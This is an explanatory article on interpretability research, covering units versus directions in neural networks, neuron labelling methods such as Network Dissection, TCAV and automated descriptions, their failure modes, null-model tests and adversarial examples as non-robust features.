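# Human Names for Neural Network Representations, and Whether to Interpret Single Units

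## Units, directions and what it means to interpret them

An artificial neural network is a computer program that turns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into an output by multiplying and adding many numbers. A training procedure adjusts these numbers until the outputs are good, so no programmer writes the network's rules, and even its makers don't fully know how it works. Interpretability is the research field that tries to find out. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, uses the term mechanistic interpretability for the branch that studies how a model's internal computations produce its behaviour.

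Much of the work of interpreting a neural network consists of naming parts of its internal activity. For example, a researcher might notice a pattern that appears whenever the network processes a picture of a dog, and label it "dog". The label stands for a human concept, meaning a way of grouping things that some person uses and can communicate. Some critics doubt that human words fit what happens inside a network at all. Others accept the words but disagree about whether to apply them to single elements of the network or to patterns across many elements.

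### Layers, units and directions

A network computes in stages called layers. For a given input, the state of a layer is a list of numbers, h = (h₁, h₂, …, hₙ). A unit, or neuron, is one position in that list, and the number in that position is the unit's activation for that input. Because the positions stay the same when the input changes, it makes sense to ask what the seventh unit, for example, does in general.

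A direction is a recipe for combining the entries into one quantity. It consists of a weight for each unit, and its value for a given input is the weighted sum

w · h = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + wₙhₙ.

The term "direction" comes from geometry. A list of n numbers is a point in n-dimensional space, and the weights define a line through that space along which to measure. A single unit is the direction with a weight of 1 on that unit and 0 on all the others, so very few of the possible directions are single units.

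### What a neuron does in a transformer

Language models such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives each token its own list of numbers. Each layer then changes that list in two steps. An attention module brings in information from other tokens, and a multi-layer perceptron, or MLP, transforms the result at each token separately. Neither step overwrites the list. Each adds its output to what is already there:

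state after the layer = state before it + attention output + MLP output.

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running total the residual stream and treats it as a communication channel. Whatever a layer adds stays available to all later layers unless one of them removes it.

The MLP is where the neurons are. Leaving aside some small constant terms, its output for a state x is a sum with one term per neuron:

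MLP(x) = f(x · k₁)v₁ + f(x · k₂)v₂ + … + f(x · kₘ)vₘ.

Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*, use this form to analyze the MLP neuron by neuron. Each neuron has two fixed lists of numbers, a key k and a value v. The key sets the activation, which *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) describes as a measure of how well the input matches the neuron's learned pattern. The function f is a simple nonlinear one that, in many networks, turns negative numbers into zero. The neuron then multiplies its value vector by the activation and adds the result to the stream.

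Suppose the stream has only three numbers, x = (2, −1, 0.5), and a neuron has key (1, 0, 2) and value (0, 1, −1). The match is 2 + 0 + 1 = 3, which is positive, so the activation is 3. The neuron adds 3 × (0, 1, −1) = (0, 3, −3), and if no other neuron is active, the state becomes (2, 2, −2.5). If the match were negative, the neuron would add nothing. Real models are larger. The version of GPT-2, an OpenAI language model from 2019, that Geva and colleagues studied has 768 numbers in the stream and 3,072 neurons in each of its 12 layers, or 36,864 neurons in all. That is four neurons per stream dimension in each layer, a ratio Elhage and colleagues describe as typical.

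Training fixes a neuron's value vector, and only its activation varies from input to input, so the neuron can only add more or less of the same vector to the stream. To interpret it, we need to find out which inputs raise its activation and what its vector does later in the model. The model's last step scores every item in the vocabulary by comparing that item's vector with the final state. Geva and colleagues score the vocabulary against a single value vector in the same way, to see which words the neuron makes more likely. For one neuron in GPT-2, the high-scoring words include "drinks", "coffee", "tea" and "soda", but also "burgers" and "sushi". The person labelling that neuron has to judge whether to call it "drinks" or "things on a café menu".

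Many current models, including Meta's Llama 3, use a gated MLP, in which each neuron's activation is the product of two readings of the stream, as *The Transfer Neurons Hypothesis* (2025) describes for the models it examines. The output is still a sum of fixed value vectors, each multiplied by its neuron's activation. But one of the two readings can be negative, so a neuron can subtract its value vector as well as add it, and a full account of the neuron has to cover both cases.

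The function f acts on each neuron separately, so researchers say that the neurons form a privileged basis. The residual stream has no such basis. Elhage and colleagues point out that an engineer could rotate the whole stream, mixing all its entries, and rotate the surrounding weights to match, and the model would behave exactly as before. The choice of entries is therefore arbitrary. The same can't be done to the neurons, because f would then act on the wrong numbers. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) therefore count as neurons the activations inside the MLP, before the multiplication by the value vectors. They criticize earlier comparisons for using the entries of the MLP's output, which have no privileged basis. Since "neurons" can refer to either, it helps to check which one a claim is about.

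### Three things to name

Early interpretability work mostly examined neurons by hand, one at a time. A researcher collects the inputs that activate a neuron most and looks for what they share. Barez and colleagues describe the ideal case as a neuron that activates strongly on the word "blue" and stays near zero elsewhere. Turning its activation up or down also moves the model's output towards or away from blue things.

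Probing starts with a concept the researcher chooses, such as positive sentiment. The researcher collects examples with and without it, then trains a simple classifier to tell the two sets apart from a layer's activations. The classifier's weights are a direction. If the probe is accurate on new examples, the activations contain information about the concept, but the network may never use it.

A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that rebuilds a layer's activations as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set, and it needs no labelled examples. Training typically penalises both the error in the rebuilt activations and the total strength of the directions in use, so most directions stay at zero for any one input. The autoencoders that Arora and colleagues used have eight times as many directions as the layer has entries. In one common variant, the designer caps the number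 of directions active at once, often between 32 and 150. A transcoder is a related network that learns to predict an MLP's output from its input, using its own sparsely active units. It therefore imitates the MLP's computation, while an autoencoder only redescribes the result.

These methods differ in when a representation is given a human name. A researcher training a probe chooses the name first, and that choice determines which direction they find. For a neuron or a sparse autoencoder feature, a person or a language model looks through the inputs that activate it strongly and then proposes a description.

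### Ablation

None of this shows that the network depends on the thing with the label. The usual test is ablation: switch off a unit or a direction, run the network again and see what changes. To switch off a unit, the researcher overwrites its activation with a fixed number. To switch off a direction w, the researcher subtracts from the layer's activations whatever lies along it,

h − ((w · h) / (w · w)) w,

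and leaves the rest alone.

The choice of the fixed number matters. Zero is the simplest choice, but *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) reports the complaint that it is arbitrary. If a unit's activation normally stays between 5 and 7, setting it to zero may break the network for reasons unrelated to what the unit represents. The main alternative is mean ablation, which sets the unit to its average activation over some set of inputs. This removes what varies between inputs and keeps what is constant, so if every sentence in the set is grammatical English, the unit's contribution to ordinary grammar can survive while its contribution to the particular task disappears.

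Removing anything from a network tends to do some harm, so a drop in performance needs a comparison. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) ablate a group of neurons that seems to matter for a task, then ablate a random group of the same size as a control, and count only the extra damage. They used zero ablation and reached the same conclusions when they repeated the work with mean ablation. Arora and colleagues also run the reverse test, in which they keep a small group of neurons, ablate the others, and measure how much of the original behaviour remains. An ablation that changes nothing is harder to interpret than one that does damage, because the unit may be idle, or another part of the network may carry the same information and compensate for the loss.

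### Vehicle and content

Researchers often call the things they name "features", but they use the word in two senses, which causes confusion. *What the hell is a representation, anyway?*, an essay for interpretability researchers, collects examples of both from well-known papers. Sometimes features are parts of the network, connected to one another by weights, and sometimes they are properties of pictures that the network detects, such as whiskers or the colour red.

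Philosophers of mind distinguish the vehicle of a representation, the thing inside the system that does the representing, from its content, which is what it represents. In an image classifier, the vehicle might be one unit's activation or the value of a direction, and the content might be fur. Shea (2007), in *Content and its vehicles in connectionist systems*, urged people who discuss neural networks to be explicit about which kind of entity they think carries content. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, distinguish research into what a model represents from research into which vehicles carry that content. Here "feature" means the property of the input, and "unit" or "direction" means the thing in the network.

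Content is the harder of the two to pin down, because many contents fit the same activity. Williams and colleagues ask what would make a vehicle represent cats rather than cat-shaped things. One answer appeals to causal role, holding that an internal state is about whatever makes sense of its place between the inputs and the behaviour. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) develops that answer for neural networks and adds that the vehicles it picks out are not, in general, individual neurons or even sets of neurons.

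### Two neurons and three animals

Suppose a layer has two units, A and B, and the network's only inputs are dogs, sheep and geese. The activations below are made up.

| Animal in the picture | Unit A | Unit B | Direction A − B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Sheep | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Goose | 0 | 1 | −1 |

Unit A is active for both dogs and sheep, so A alone can't be used to tell them apart. Unit B is active for both sheep and geese, so it has the same problem. But the pair of activations is different for each animal, and the direction A − B separates all three with a single number. This is a distributed code for the animals. A localist code would give each animal its own unit, which is impossible with three animals and only two units. The superposition hypothesis holds that real networks have a similar shortage of units on a large scale.

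The effect of ablation depends on how we divide up these two numbers. Setting A to zero, or to its average of two thirds, makes sheep and geese identical but keeps dogs distinct. Ablating the direction A − B moves both dogs and geese to (0.5, 0.5) and leaves sheep at (1, 1). Both interventions do real damage, so both A and A − B pass the test of making a difference to the network.

Unit A can be labelled "four-legged" instead of "dog or sheep", since dogs and sheep have four legs and geese have two. The other unit can be labelled "grass-eating", since sheep and geese graze and dogs do not. With these labels each unit has one clear meaning, so the same layer is distributed with respect to species but localist with respect to legs and diet. The table is not enough to determine which description is right. "Furry" fits unit A just as well as "four-legged", and we would need a picture of an animal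 like a lizard, which has four legs but no fur, to begin to choose between them.

The first dispute about labels is whether a human name distorts the content of the pattern it is given to. The second is whether an explanation of the network should be about single units.

Even if someone proved that A and B are the right vehicles, the label "four-legged" might be wrong, and A might track some regularity in the pictures that nobody has a word for. If the right vehicle is instead A − B, "dog" might describe its positive end accurately, or it might only reflect that a researcher went looking for dogs. A critic who distrusts the names on directions therefore can't solve the problem just by switching to neurons, because neurons need names too. An experiment in which directions beat neurons, or neurons beat directions, also doesn't show that anybody's labels are correct. The choice of label and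 the choice of vehicle are connected in the case of probes, where researchers use a human category to select the vehicle. Even there, the accuracy of the category and the choice between one unit and many need separate evidence.

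## What must be true for a label to be correct

To call a unit "airplane" is to make a claim about the network, and the claim can be false. Freiesleben (2023), in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, sets out what would make it true. The account starts from two things a concept lets a person do. Someone who has the concept of a metro can tell which transport systems are metros, and a child who has the concept of addition can solve sums they have never seen before. A part U of a model represents a learned concept C if it meets one condition for each of these abilities:

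- Coactivation: U is active when the model receives instances of C.
- Functional role: removing or manipulating U takes away or changes what C does in the model's predictions.

U can be a single unit, a direction or something larger. If U represented addition, it would be active whenever the network adds, and removing it would make the network fail at sums it could do before. Freiesleben treats both conditions as matters of degree, since perfect representation is rare.

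Taken literally, both conditions are too easy to meet. A unit that is active on every input is active on every picture of an airplane, so coactivation must also require the unit to be inactive on other inputs. Similarly, if removing a unit ruins all of a network's predictions, it ruins those about airplanes too, so the label is justified only if the removal mainly harms predictions about airplanes.

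The conditions also don't settle whether a unit's activity is about airplanes in the way the word "airplane" is. *The Representational Status of Deep Learning Models* (2023) reserves "representation" for things that stand in a representational relation, and treats the word's use for activation patterns as a separate, functional sense. It warns that many interpretability efforts assume a richer kind of representation than anyone has established. Freiesleben's conditions require less, and experiments can test them.

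### Extension and meaning

*Methods for identifying emergent concepts in deep neural networks* (Räz, 2023) uses Gottlob Frege's distinction between a concept's extension and its meaning to review methods for detecting concepts. The extension is the collection of things the concept applies to. The meaning includes links to other concepts, such as the fact that a cat is an animal and usually has fur and four legs. In Räz's terms, a network has a concept's extension if its activations pick out the right inputs, and it has part of the meaning if it also represents some of those links. Räz thinks networks do learn links. One network, trained only to classify scenes, seems to have developed a concept of airplanes while learning to recognise airfields and hangars.

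Researchers specify or recognise a concept through a limited set of examples, and any such set fits several meanings. Where a person sees a plane, a unit may be responding to a shiny tube with horizontal bars. If every shiny tube in the test pictures belongs to a plane, a coactivation test supports the labels "plane" and "shiny tube" equally well. Ablation doesn't distinguish them either, because removing a tube detector would also make the network worse at recognising planes.

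As a partial remedy, Räz proposes combining methods that have different weaknesses. For example, feature visualization computes an artificial image that activates a unit as strongly as possible, while other methods use real photographs. Agreement between them should raise confidence in a label. But a person still has to look at the pictures and recognise a plane, so agreement can't rule out an error that the methods share. Räz also suggests synthetic datasets with labels for parts and textures as well as whole objects. These look more promising for this problem because their makers could include shiny tubes that are not planes.

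### Proxies for concepts

Boge (2024), in *Functional Concept Proxies and the Actually Smart Hans Problem*, argues that networks have functional concept proxies, which fall short of concepts. A functional concept proxy, defined relative to a set of tasks T, plays the same causal role as a concept in every task in T but fails to do so in at least one task outside T.

Boge's main example is a network that generates pictures. Bau and colleagues (2018) found units whose activity matched the trees in its pictures, and as they ablated more of these units, the network drew fewer trees. Within that task, the units meet both of Freiesleben's conditions. But other units produced greyish-violet smudges in its pictures of bedrooms, and the researchers improved the pictures by ablating those units. A person who understands bedrooms would not learn that smudges go with beds. Boge concludes that the network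 had learned only which patterns of pixels occur together.

The smudges are weak evidence about the trees, because different units produce the smudges, and a network could have a good concept of a tree despite a defect elsewhere. Boge's definition is useful even without that argument, because it ties a label's correctness to a range of inputs. "Tree" may be right for a unit on ordinary photographs but wrong on cartoons, and a researcher who has only used photographs can't know whether the label holds for cartoons.

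### Network Dissection

Bau, Zhou and colleagues introduced Network Dissection in 2017 to label the units of image classifiers automatically. In the networks they studied, a unit is a filter that the network applies at every position in the picture, so its activations form a map. The procedure has four steps:

1. Collect pictures in which people have marked the regions that show each concept on a list, such as "airplane" or "grass".
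2. Run the pictures through the network and record the unit's map for each one.
3. Set a threshold so high that the unit exceeds it only about 0.5% of the time. The positions above the threshold are the unit's active area.
4. Compare the active area with the marked regions for each concept.

The comparison uses a measure called intersection over union. If A(x) is the unit's active area in picture x and M(x) is the region marked for the concept, then

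IoU = Σₓ |A(x) ∩ M(x)| / Σₓ |A(x) ∪ M(x)|.

The numerator is the number of positions in both areas, and the denominator is the number in at least one. A perfect match scores 1. A unit counts as a detector for a concept if its IoU is above 0.04.

Freiesleben finds that threshold surprisingly low. If the active area and the marked region each cover 1,000 positions, an overlap of 77 is enough, since 77 / (2,000 − 77) = 0.04. A unit can therefore be labeled "airplane" when more than nine tenths of its active area lies outside the marked region. Even the best example units that Bau and colleagues show reach an IoU of only about 0.3, which means an overlap of about 46% if the two areas are equal in size.

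The scores are low partly because of the method. If a concept covers 5% of all positions and the unit's active area covers 0.5%, the IoU can't exceed 0.1, even when the whole active area falls inside the concept. A low score therefore doesn't show whether a unit responds to the wrong things or to a small part of the right thing, such as an airplane's tail.

Network Dissection tests only for coactivation with concepts on the researchers' list, not for functional role. Freiesleben therefore turns to a 2018 follow-up study in which the researchers removed units. Removal had little effect on overall accuracy, but accuracy on particular classes fell by about 8% on average and by 50% in one extreme case. In one network up to 37 units match "airplane", and Freiesleben infers that removing all 37 would probably do only minor harm. That inference is risky because the units may compensate for one another,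 in which case removing all of them could do far more harm than the average suggests.

### Concept activation vectors

Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues introduced testing with concept activation vectors (TCAV) in 2018. The method labels directions, and it extends the probes described earlier by testing whether the labeled direction affects the output.

1. Train a probe on one layer to separate pictures that show a concept, such as "red", from random pictures. Its weights form a vector v at right angles to the boundary between the two sets, called the normal vector.
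2. For each picture x of some class, such as fire engines, work out whether a small step along v raises the network's score for that class.
3. Count the pictures for which it does.

If f is the class score as a function of the layer's activations h(x), the effect of a small step is the slope

S(x) = ∇f(h(x)) · v,

where ∇f lists how fast the score changes with each activation. The TCAV score is the share of the class's pictures for which S(x) is positive. If a step towards "red" raises the fire-engine score for 170 out of 200 fire engines, the TCAV score is 0.85.

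The probe's accuracy on new pictures tests coactivation. Counting the slopes tests part of functional role, because it shows whether changing the direction would change the prediction. The count is limited because 170 tiny increases count as much as 170 large ones, and nobody removes the direction to see what the network can do without it. Still, Freiesleben reports that Kim and colleagues used it to find a classifier that relied on colours such as red to recognise fire engines, and another that associated aprons with women.

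Whether a vector's label is correct depends on the examples used to compute the vector. If basketballs are the only orange objects in the concept dataset, a vector labelled "basketball" may represent the color orange instead. A high TCAV score would then show that the color matters to the prediction, but the researcher would attribute the effect to basketballs.

### Automatic description

A language model has too many neurons for people to describe by hand. In 2023 Bills, Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI used language models to do the work for the neurons of GPT-2 XL:

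1. Collect passages of text and record the neuron's activation on each token.
2. Show a language model passages that activate the neuron, with the activations, and ask for a short description of what the neuron responds to.
3. Give the description to a simulator, a language model that can't see the real activations, and have it predict the activation on each token.
4. Score the description by the correlation between the predicted activations sᵢ and the real ones aᵢ.

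The correlation is

r = Σ(aᵢ − ā)(sᵢ − s̄) / √(Σ(aᵢ − ā)² · Σ(sᵢ − s̄)²),

where ā and s̄ are the averages. It is 1 if the predictions rise and fall exactly in step with the neuron, and around 0 if the description is no help.

Simulation takes a lot of compute, so Paulo and colleagues (2024) devised two tests that need less and use only yes-or-no judgements. In detection, a language model reads the description and picks out the passages that contain activating tokens. In fuzzing, the researchers mark certain tokens in each passage, and the model judges whether the marked tokens are the ones that activate the neuron.

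All three scores measure coactivation without changing anything inside the network, so even a perfect score does not test functional role. A low score is also ambiguous, because the description may be wrong or the simulator may have misapplied a good one.

### A label that fits only the strongest activations

Suppose a researcher runs 100,000 sentences through a language model and looks at the 20 that activate one neuron most. All 20 are about baseball, so the researcher labels the neuron "baseball". The full counts, which are made up, look like this:

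| | Neuron active | Neuron inactive | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| About baseball | 200 | 50 | 250 |
| Not about baseball | 800 | 98,950 | 99,750 |
| Total | 1,000 | 99,000 | 100,000 |

The label amounts to a prediction that the neuron is active on sentences about baseball and on no others. Its precision is the share of predicted activations that occur, 200 / 250 = 0.8. Its recall is the share of the neuron's activations that are predicted, 200 / 1,000 = 0.2. (If the neuron is instead treated as a detector of baseball, the two numbers swap.) So the neuron is active on most sentences about baseball, as coactivation literally requires, but four fifths of its activations are on other sentences. Accuracy would hide this problem, because the label is right about 99,150 of the 100,000 sentences, and nearly all of those are not about baseball and do not activate the neuron.

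A defender of the label could reply that weak activations hardly matter. If the neuron's activation is 10 on each of the 200 baseball sentences and 1 on each of the other 800, baseball accounts for 2,000 of its total activation of 2,800, or 71%. The researcher could test whether the neuron has a functional role on the other 800 sentences by ablating it on those sentences alone and checking whether the network's predictions change.

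In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) tested the neuron descriptions from Bills and colleagues in both ways. They checked whether each neuron is active on all and only the text that its description picks out, then intervened on the neuron to see whether the described concept affects the output through it. Even the highest-confidence descriptions had high error rates, and the neurons had little or no causal effect of the kind described.

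One response is to give a neuron more than one label. In *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM*, Kopf, Feldhus and colleagues (2025) sample 1,000 text excerpts from the top 1% of a unit's activations, sort them by meaning into five clusters, and have a language model describe each cluster. For the imaginary baseball neuron, the top 1% would include all 1,000 active sentences, so the method could reveal what the other 800 have in common.

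To score a description, Kopf and colleagues have a language model write ten texts that fit it and compare them with 1,000 unrelated texts. The score is the share of pairs in which the fitting text activates the unit more, so chance is 0.5. On neurons in GPT-2 XL, the single descriptions from Bills and colleagues average 0.64. The best of PRISM's five descriptions averages 0.85, but picking the best of five gives PRISM an advantage, and the average over all five is only 0.65. The extra descriptions seem to catch things that a single one misses, although a typical one is no more accurate. PRISM's descriptions also fit less well outside the top quarter of the activation range, and using a fixed number of clusters doesn't guarantee that the five cover everything important.

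### Labels that change with the dataset

Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, looked for the meanings of neurons in BERT, a language model from Google. They collected 624,712 sentences from four sources: Quora questions, passages from a question-answering dataset based on Wikipedia, a random sample of Wikipedia, and online novels. For a given neuron, they examined the ten sentences from each source that activated it most.

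Neuron 221 had a clear but different meaning in each source described. On Quora, the sentences that activated it most strongly asked about the meaning of songs. In the question-answering passages, they reported events and began with a date. In the novels, they described characters pulling documents, business cards and walkie-talkies out of bags and pockets. A researcher with only one of these datasets would have had no reason to doubt the label it suggested.

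To see how common this was, two annotators judged each set of ten sentences without knowing whether it was a direction's top ten or a random draw. Both annotators found a pattern in 80% of the sets for 25 randomly chosen neurons, 82% of the sets for 33 random directions, and 14% of 29 random draws. Each neuron had an average of 2.5 distinct patterns across the four sources.

Bolukbasi and colleagues use "neurons" to mean the 768 entries of the final layer's output, not the activations inside an MLP. Given the argument about rotating the residual stream, there is little reason to expect these entries to be more meaningful than any other direction. Their result for random directions therefore shows how easily people find patterns in top sentences, but it can't show that MLP neurons are no better than random directions.

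Bolukbasi and colleagues trace the illusion to three causes. The four sources occupy different regions of BERT's activation space, so the top sentences along any direction come from a different region for each source. Within a region, sentences with similar meanings lie close together, so the top ten tend to resemble one another whether or not the direction represents what they share. Annotators also differ in how readily they see patterns, reporting between 0.56 and 1.6 per direction.

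Some directions kept their meaning across datasets. The researchers divided each of the four datasets into fifths by a neuron's activation and checked whether a given word became steadily more or less common from one fifth to the next. Within a single dataset, this happened for 23% to 30% of the pairs of neurons and words, compared with 1.7% expected by chance. It happened in all four datasets for 1.9% of pairs, far more than chance would produce if the datasets were independent. But most patterns found in one dataset don't carry over to the other three.

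Neo, Cohen and Barez (2024), in *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers*, argue that some neurons may not be subject to this illusion. They study neurons that promote a particular next token, because these should behave more consistently across contexts, and they use prompts from at least two parts of a diverse text collection. They accept that the illusion could still arise if a neuron's strongest activations all come from one kind of text, and leave weaker activations for future work.

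### Readable features in untrained networks

If a labelling method works by finding what a network has learned, it should find much less in a network that has learned nothing. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, checked this for sparse autoencoders. They used Pythia, a family of language models, in sizes from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and trained autoencoders on several versions of each:

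- the normal trained model;
- the model as it was before any training;
- the model with all its weights replaced by random numbers of a similar size;
- the same, but keeping the trained embeddings, the lists of numbers that stand for tokens at the input and output;
- a control, in which each token receives fresh random numbers every time it appears, so that no word has a stable identity.

For each autoencoder, they sampled 100 features, had a language model describe them, and scored the descriptions, mainly by fuzzing. In the largest model, scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the control scored near chance. The gap between the trained and random versions was wider in small models. Bricken and colleagues (2023) had also found that such scores distinguish trained from random networks when the transformer has only one layer.

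The features themselves suggest why the scores were so close. Random weights scramble the numbers for a word, but they scramble them in much the same way each time, so an autoencoder can still find a direction that is active on that word. Many features in the random models respond to a single token, such as "tasks" or "small". To measure this, Heap and colleagues computed the entropy of each feature's activation over tokens,

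H = −Σₜ pₜ log pₜ,

where pₜ is the share of the feature's total activation that falls on token t. A feature that responds to one token has an entropy of 0, and one that spreads its activity over many tokens has a high entropy. In the trained models, entropy rose in later layers, as one would expect if features there are more abstract. In the random models it generally stayed low.

A feature in a random network can be active on the word "tasks" and little else, so the label "the word 'tasks'" accurately describes when it is active. But the network predicts text very badly, so the feature has no useful role in its predictions. The label meets the coactivation criterion but not the functional role criterion, and a fuzzing score can't detect this failure.

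Some labels were wrong even about coactivation. One feature in a random model activated on the token "Stark" in "Starkville", "Stark Raving Solutions" and "Tony Stark". The language model's label for it was nouns for people or entities with authority over something. A reader who saw only that label would think the random model had a concept of authority.

Heap and colleagues' result is about the average score, which can be just as high for a collection of single-word detectors. They did find some features in trained models that were both spread over many tokens and well described, and they don't conclude that autoencoders learn nothing from those models.

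### Null models

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) turns this kind of comparison into a general test. The title refers to a 2009 study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and found regions of its brain whose signals predicted what was in the photographs. They had run a separate test on each of many regions without correcting for the number of tests. With a 5% false positive rate, 500 tests where there is no real effect will produce about 25 false positives.

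The paper reproduces the mistake with a BERT whose weights are random. It runs 300 sentences from film reviews through the network, breaks each layer's activations into their main directions of variation, and tests whether each direction correlates with positive or negative sentiment. Some directions pass the usual threshold for significance, though a correction for the number of tests would remove them. A probe trained on the same activations also predicts sentiment better than chance. That result is harder to dismiss, because random layers don't erase the words from a review, and a classifier can learn which words go with praise.

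A fairer comparison for a probe is therefore the same probe on a network that lacks whatever the label is supposed to describe, which the paper calls a null model. The researcher measures how well the explanation fits the real network, T, then repeats the whole procedure on B null models. The p-value is

p = (1 + number of null models that score at least T) / (B + 1).

If a sentiment probe is 85% accurate on the trained network, and 3 out of 100 random networks also reach 85%, then p = 4/101, or about 0.04. The number of random networks limits how small p can be, and with 20 it can fall below 0.05. Applying the test to probes eliminated some of the apparent discoveries and made the remaining effects substantially smaller.

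One null model gives the whole network random weights, to test whether the result depends on training. Another shuffles the labels on the examples, to test whether the method would find a fit for any labels at all. A third rotates the activations, to test whether the result depends on those particular units. A researcher claiming that single units carry a concept needs the rotation, because a direction spread over thousands of units can also beat a random network.

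Several incompatible explanations can fit a network equally well, a problem that *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls non-identifiability. Null models don't solve it. In the example with three animals, the rival labels for unit A, "four-legged" and "furry", could both pass a comparison with any number of random networks.

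## Whether human names impose human categories

A researcher can test a label once somebody has proposed it, but the proposals come from people, or from language models trained on what people wrote. Some critics conclude that naming the parts of a network makes it look more human than it is. Their argument has four premises:

1. Labelling methods either choose from a list of human words or write a description in them.
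2. They return the best match available, even when the fit is partial.
3. A network may group its inputs in ways that match no human category.
4. People predict the network's behaviour from the name, and they go wrong where the network's grouping differs from theirs.

If all four are true, names can mislead people about networks. How often they do depends mostly on the third. If mismatches are rare, or occur only on strange inputs, most names will do little harm.

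### The choice of word list

Network Dissection and TCAV satisfy the first premise by design, because both need pictures in which people have already marked concepts. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2023) tested how much the choice of pictures matters. They ran each method twice on the same network, which sorts photographs into 365 kinds of scene, once with 19,733 pictures from the ADE20k dataset and once with 10,103 from the Pascal dataset.

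Network Dissection gave 60 out of 123 neurons very different labels in the two runs. Here are four of the neurons, with the overlap score (IoU) for each label:

| Neuron | Label from ADE20k | Label from Pascal |
|---|---|---|
| 435 | runway (0.071) | airplane (0.189) |
| 446 | pool table (0.193) | TV (0.086) |
| 239 | pool table (0.069) | horse (0.171) |
| 384 | washer (0.043) | bicycle (0.201) |

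"Runway" and "airplane" could describe the same thing, unlike "pool table" and "horse." Perhaps neuron 384 responds to something round, like the door of a washing machine or the wheel of a bicycle, but neither of its labels indicates roundness. All eight labels pass the method's threshold of 0.04. Ramaswamy and colleagues found that a neuron's score for the other dataset's label was usually below the threshold, which is evidence against each neuron responding to several things.

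For TCAV, Ramaswamy and colleagues trained two vectors for each of 32 concepts, one on ADE20k and one on Pascal. The vectors were good at picking out their concepts, but the two vectors for the same concept had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.08, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. Ramaswamy and colleagues suspect that this is due to differences between the datasets. Dogs, for example, appear in 12% of Pascal's pictures and 0.5% of ADE20k's. The low similarity means that neither vector should be called "the" direction for a concept such as ceilings, but it doesn't prove that either vector has the wrong label. Units in a network are often correlated, and two quite different weightings of correlated units can give similar readings.

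The objection from vocabulary therefore applies to single neurons as much as to directions. The neurons got new names without changing, while the vectors changed and kept the same name.

The second premise is clearest in a third method, which predicts the network's output from the list of objects in each picture. With ADE20k's labels, the objects that best predict "hockey arena" include a grandstand, a goal and an ice rink. With Pascal's, they are a plaything and a road. The method can only use the labels in its dataset, and it produces an explanation even when those labels are a poor fit.

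Some of these explanations also seem to get the order of learning backwards. "Bathroom, because toilet and shower" implies that the network first detects those objects and then infers a bathroom. Ramaswamy and colleagues trained simple classifiers to detect the objects from a network's activations, and compared their scores with the scene classifier's, correcting for how common each thing is. Bathrooms scored 43.3, toilets 39.9 and showers 18.8. The median was 7.6 for all the concepts in the dataset and 37.5 for the scenes. A network that recognises bathrooms more reliably than showers probably doesn't rely on showers to find them, although it could still use a crude shower detector as one clue among many.

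The first premise is weaker for methods in which a language model writes the label, because the model can combine words freely. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, accept that any concept may have some description, though perhaps a long and cumbersome one. The second premise still applies, since a language model asked for a description will normally produce one. Ait Hou and Hwa (2026), in *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*, describe an autoencoder feature in GPT-2 with the automatic label "intensifying adjectives and adverbs describing sound or scale". The feature is active on 47.5% of their inputs, including words like "foot", "church" and "kick". No narrow phrase could describe it, so "no good description" would have been a better answer.

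### Image features that people do not use

The best-known evidence for the third premise comes from adversarial examples, which are inputs altered too slightly for people to notice but enough to make a network give a wrong answer. In one case, a network labelled a slightly altered picture of a panda "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that the altered pictures contain real evidence for the wrong answer, in a form that people can't see. Researchers had mostly treated such errors as flukes of training or of high-dimensional geometry.

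They define a feature as any function f that turns a picture x into a number. For a task with two classes, y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if it tends to agree with the class:

E[y · f(x)] ≥ ρ, for some ρ > 0.

A useful feature is robust if it still tends to agree after an adversary has made the worst small change δ to each picture:

E[min over δ of y · f(x + δ)] ≥ γ, for some γ > 0.

Suppose f is always +1 or −1 and matches the class on 90% of pictures. Its usefulness is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. If an adversary can flip f on any picture with an invisible change, the adversary can make f wrong every time, and its usefulness under attack is −1. So f is useful but not robust. Ordinary training rewards only usefulness, so it doesn't favor a dog's ears over an invisible texture that predicts dogs equally well.

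To show that such features exist, Ilyas and colleagues trained networks on nothing else:

1. Take a picture from CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and choose a different class as the target.
2. Make a tiny change to the picture so that an ordinary network assigns it to the target class.
3. Relabel the picture with the target class. To a person, a dog now has the label "frog".
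4. Train a new network from scratch on these pictures, then test it on ordinary, correctly labelled photographs.

With randomly chosen targets, the new network classified 63.3% of the ordinary photographs correctly, compared with 10% for guessing and 95.3% for a network trained normally. In a second version, the target depended on the original class, so every dog was labeled a frog. A network that learned only from the visible content of those pictures would call every ordinary dog a frog. The network actually trained on them was still right 43.7% of the time, so it must have learned a good deal from the invisible changes.

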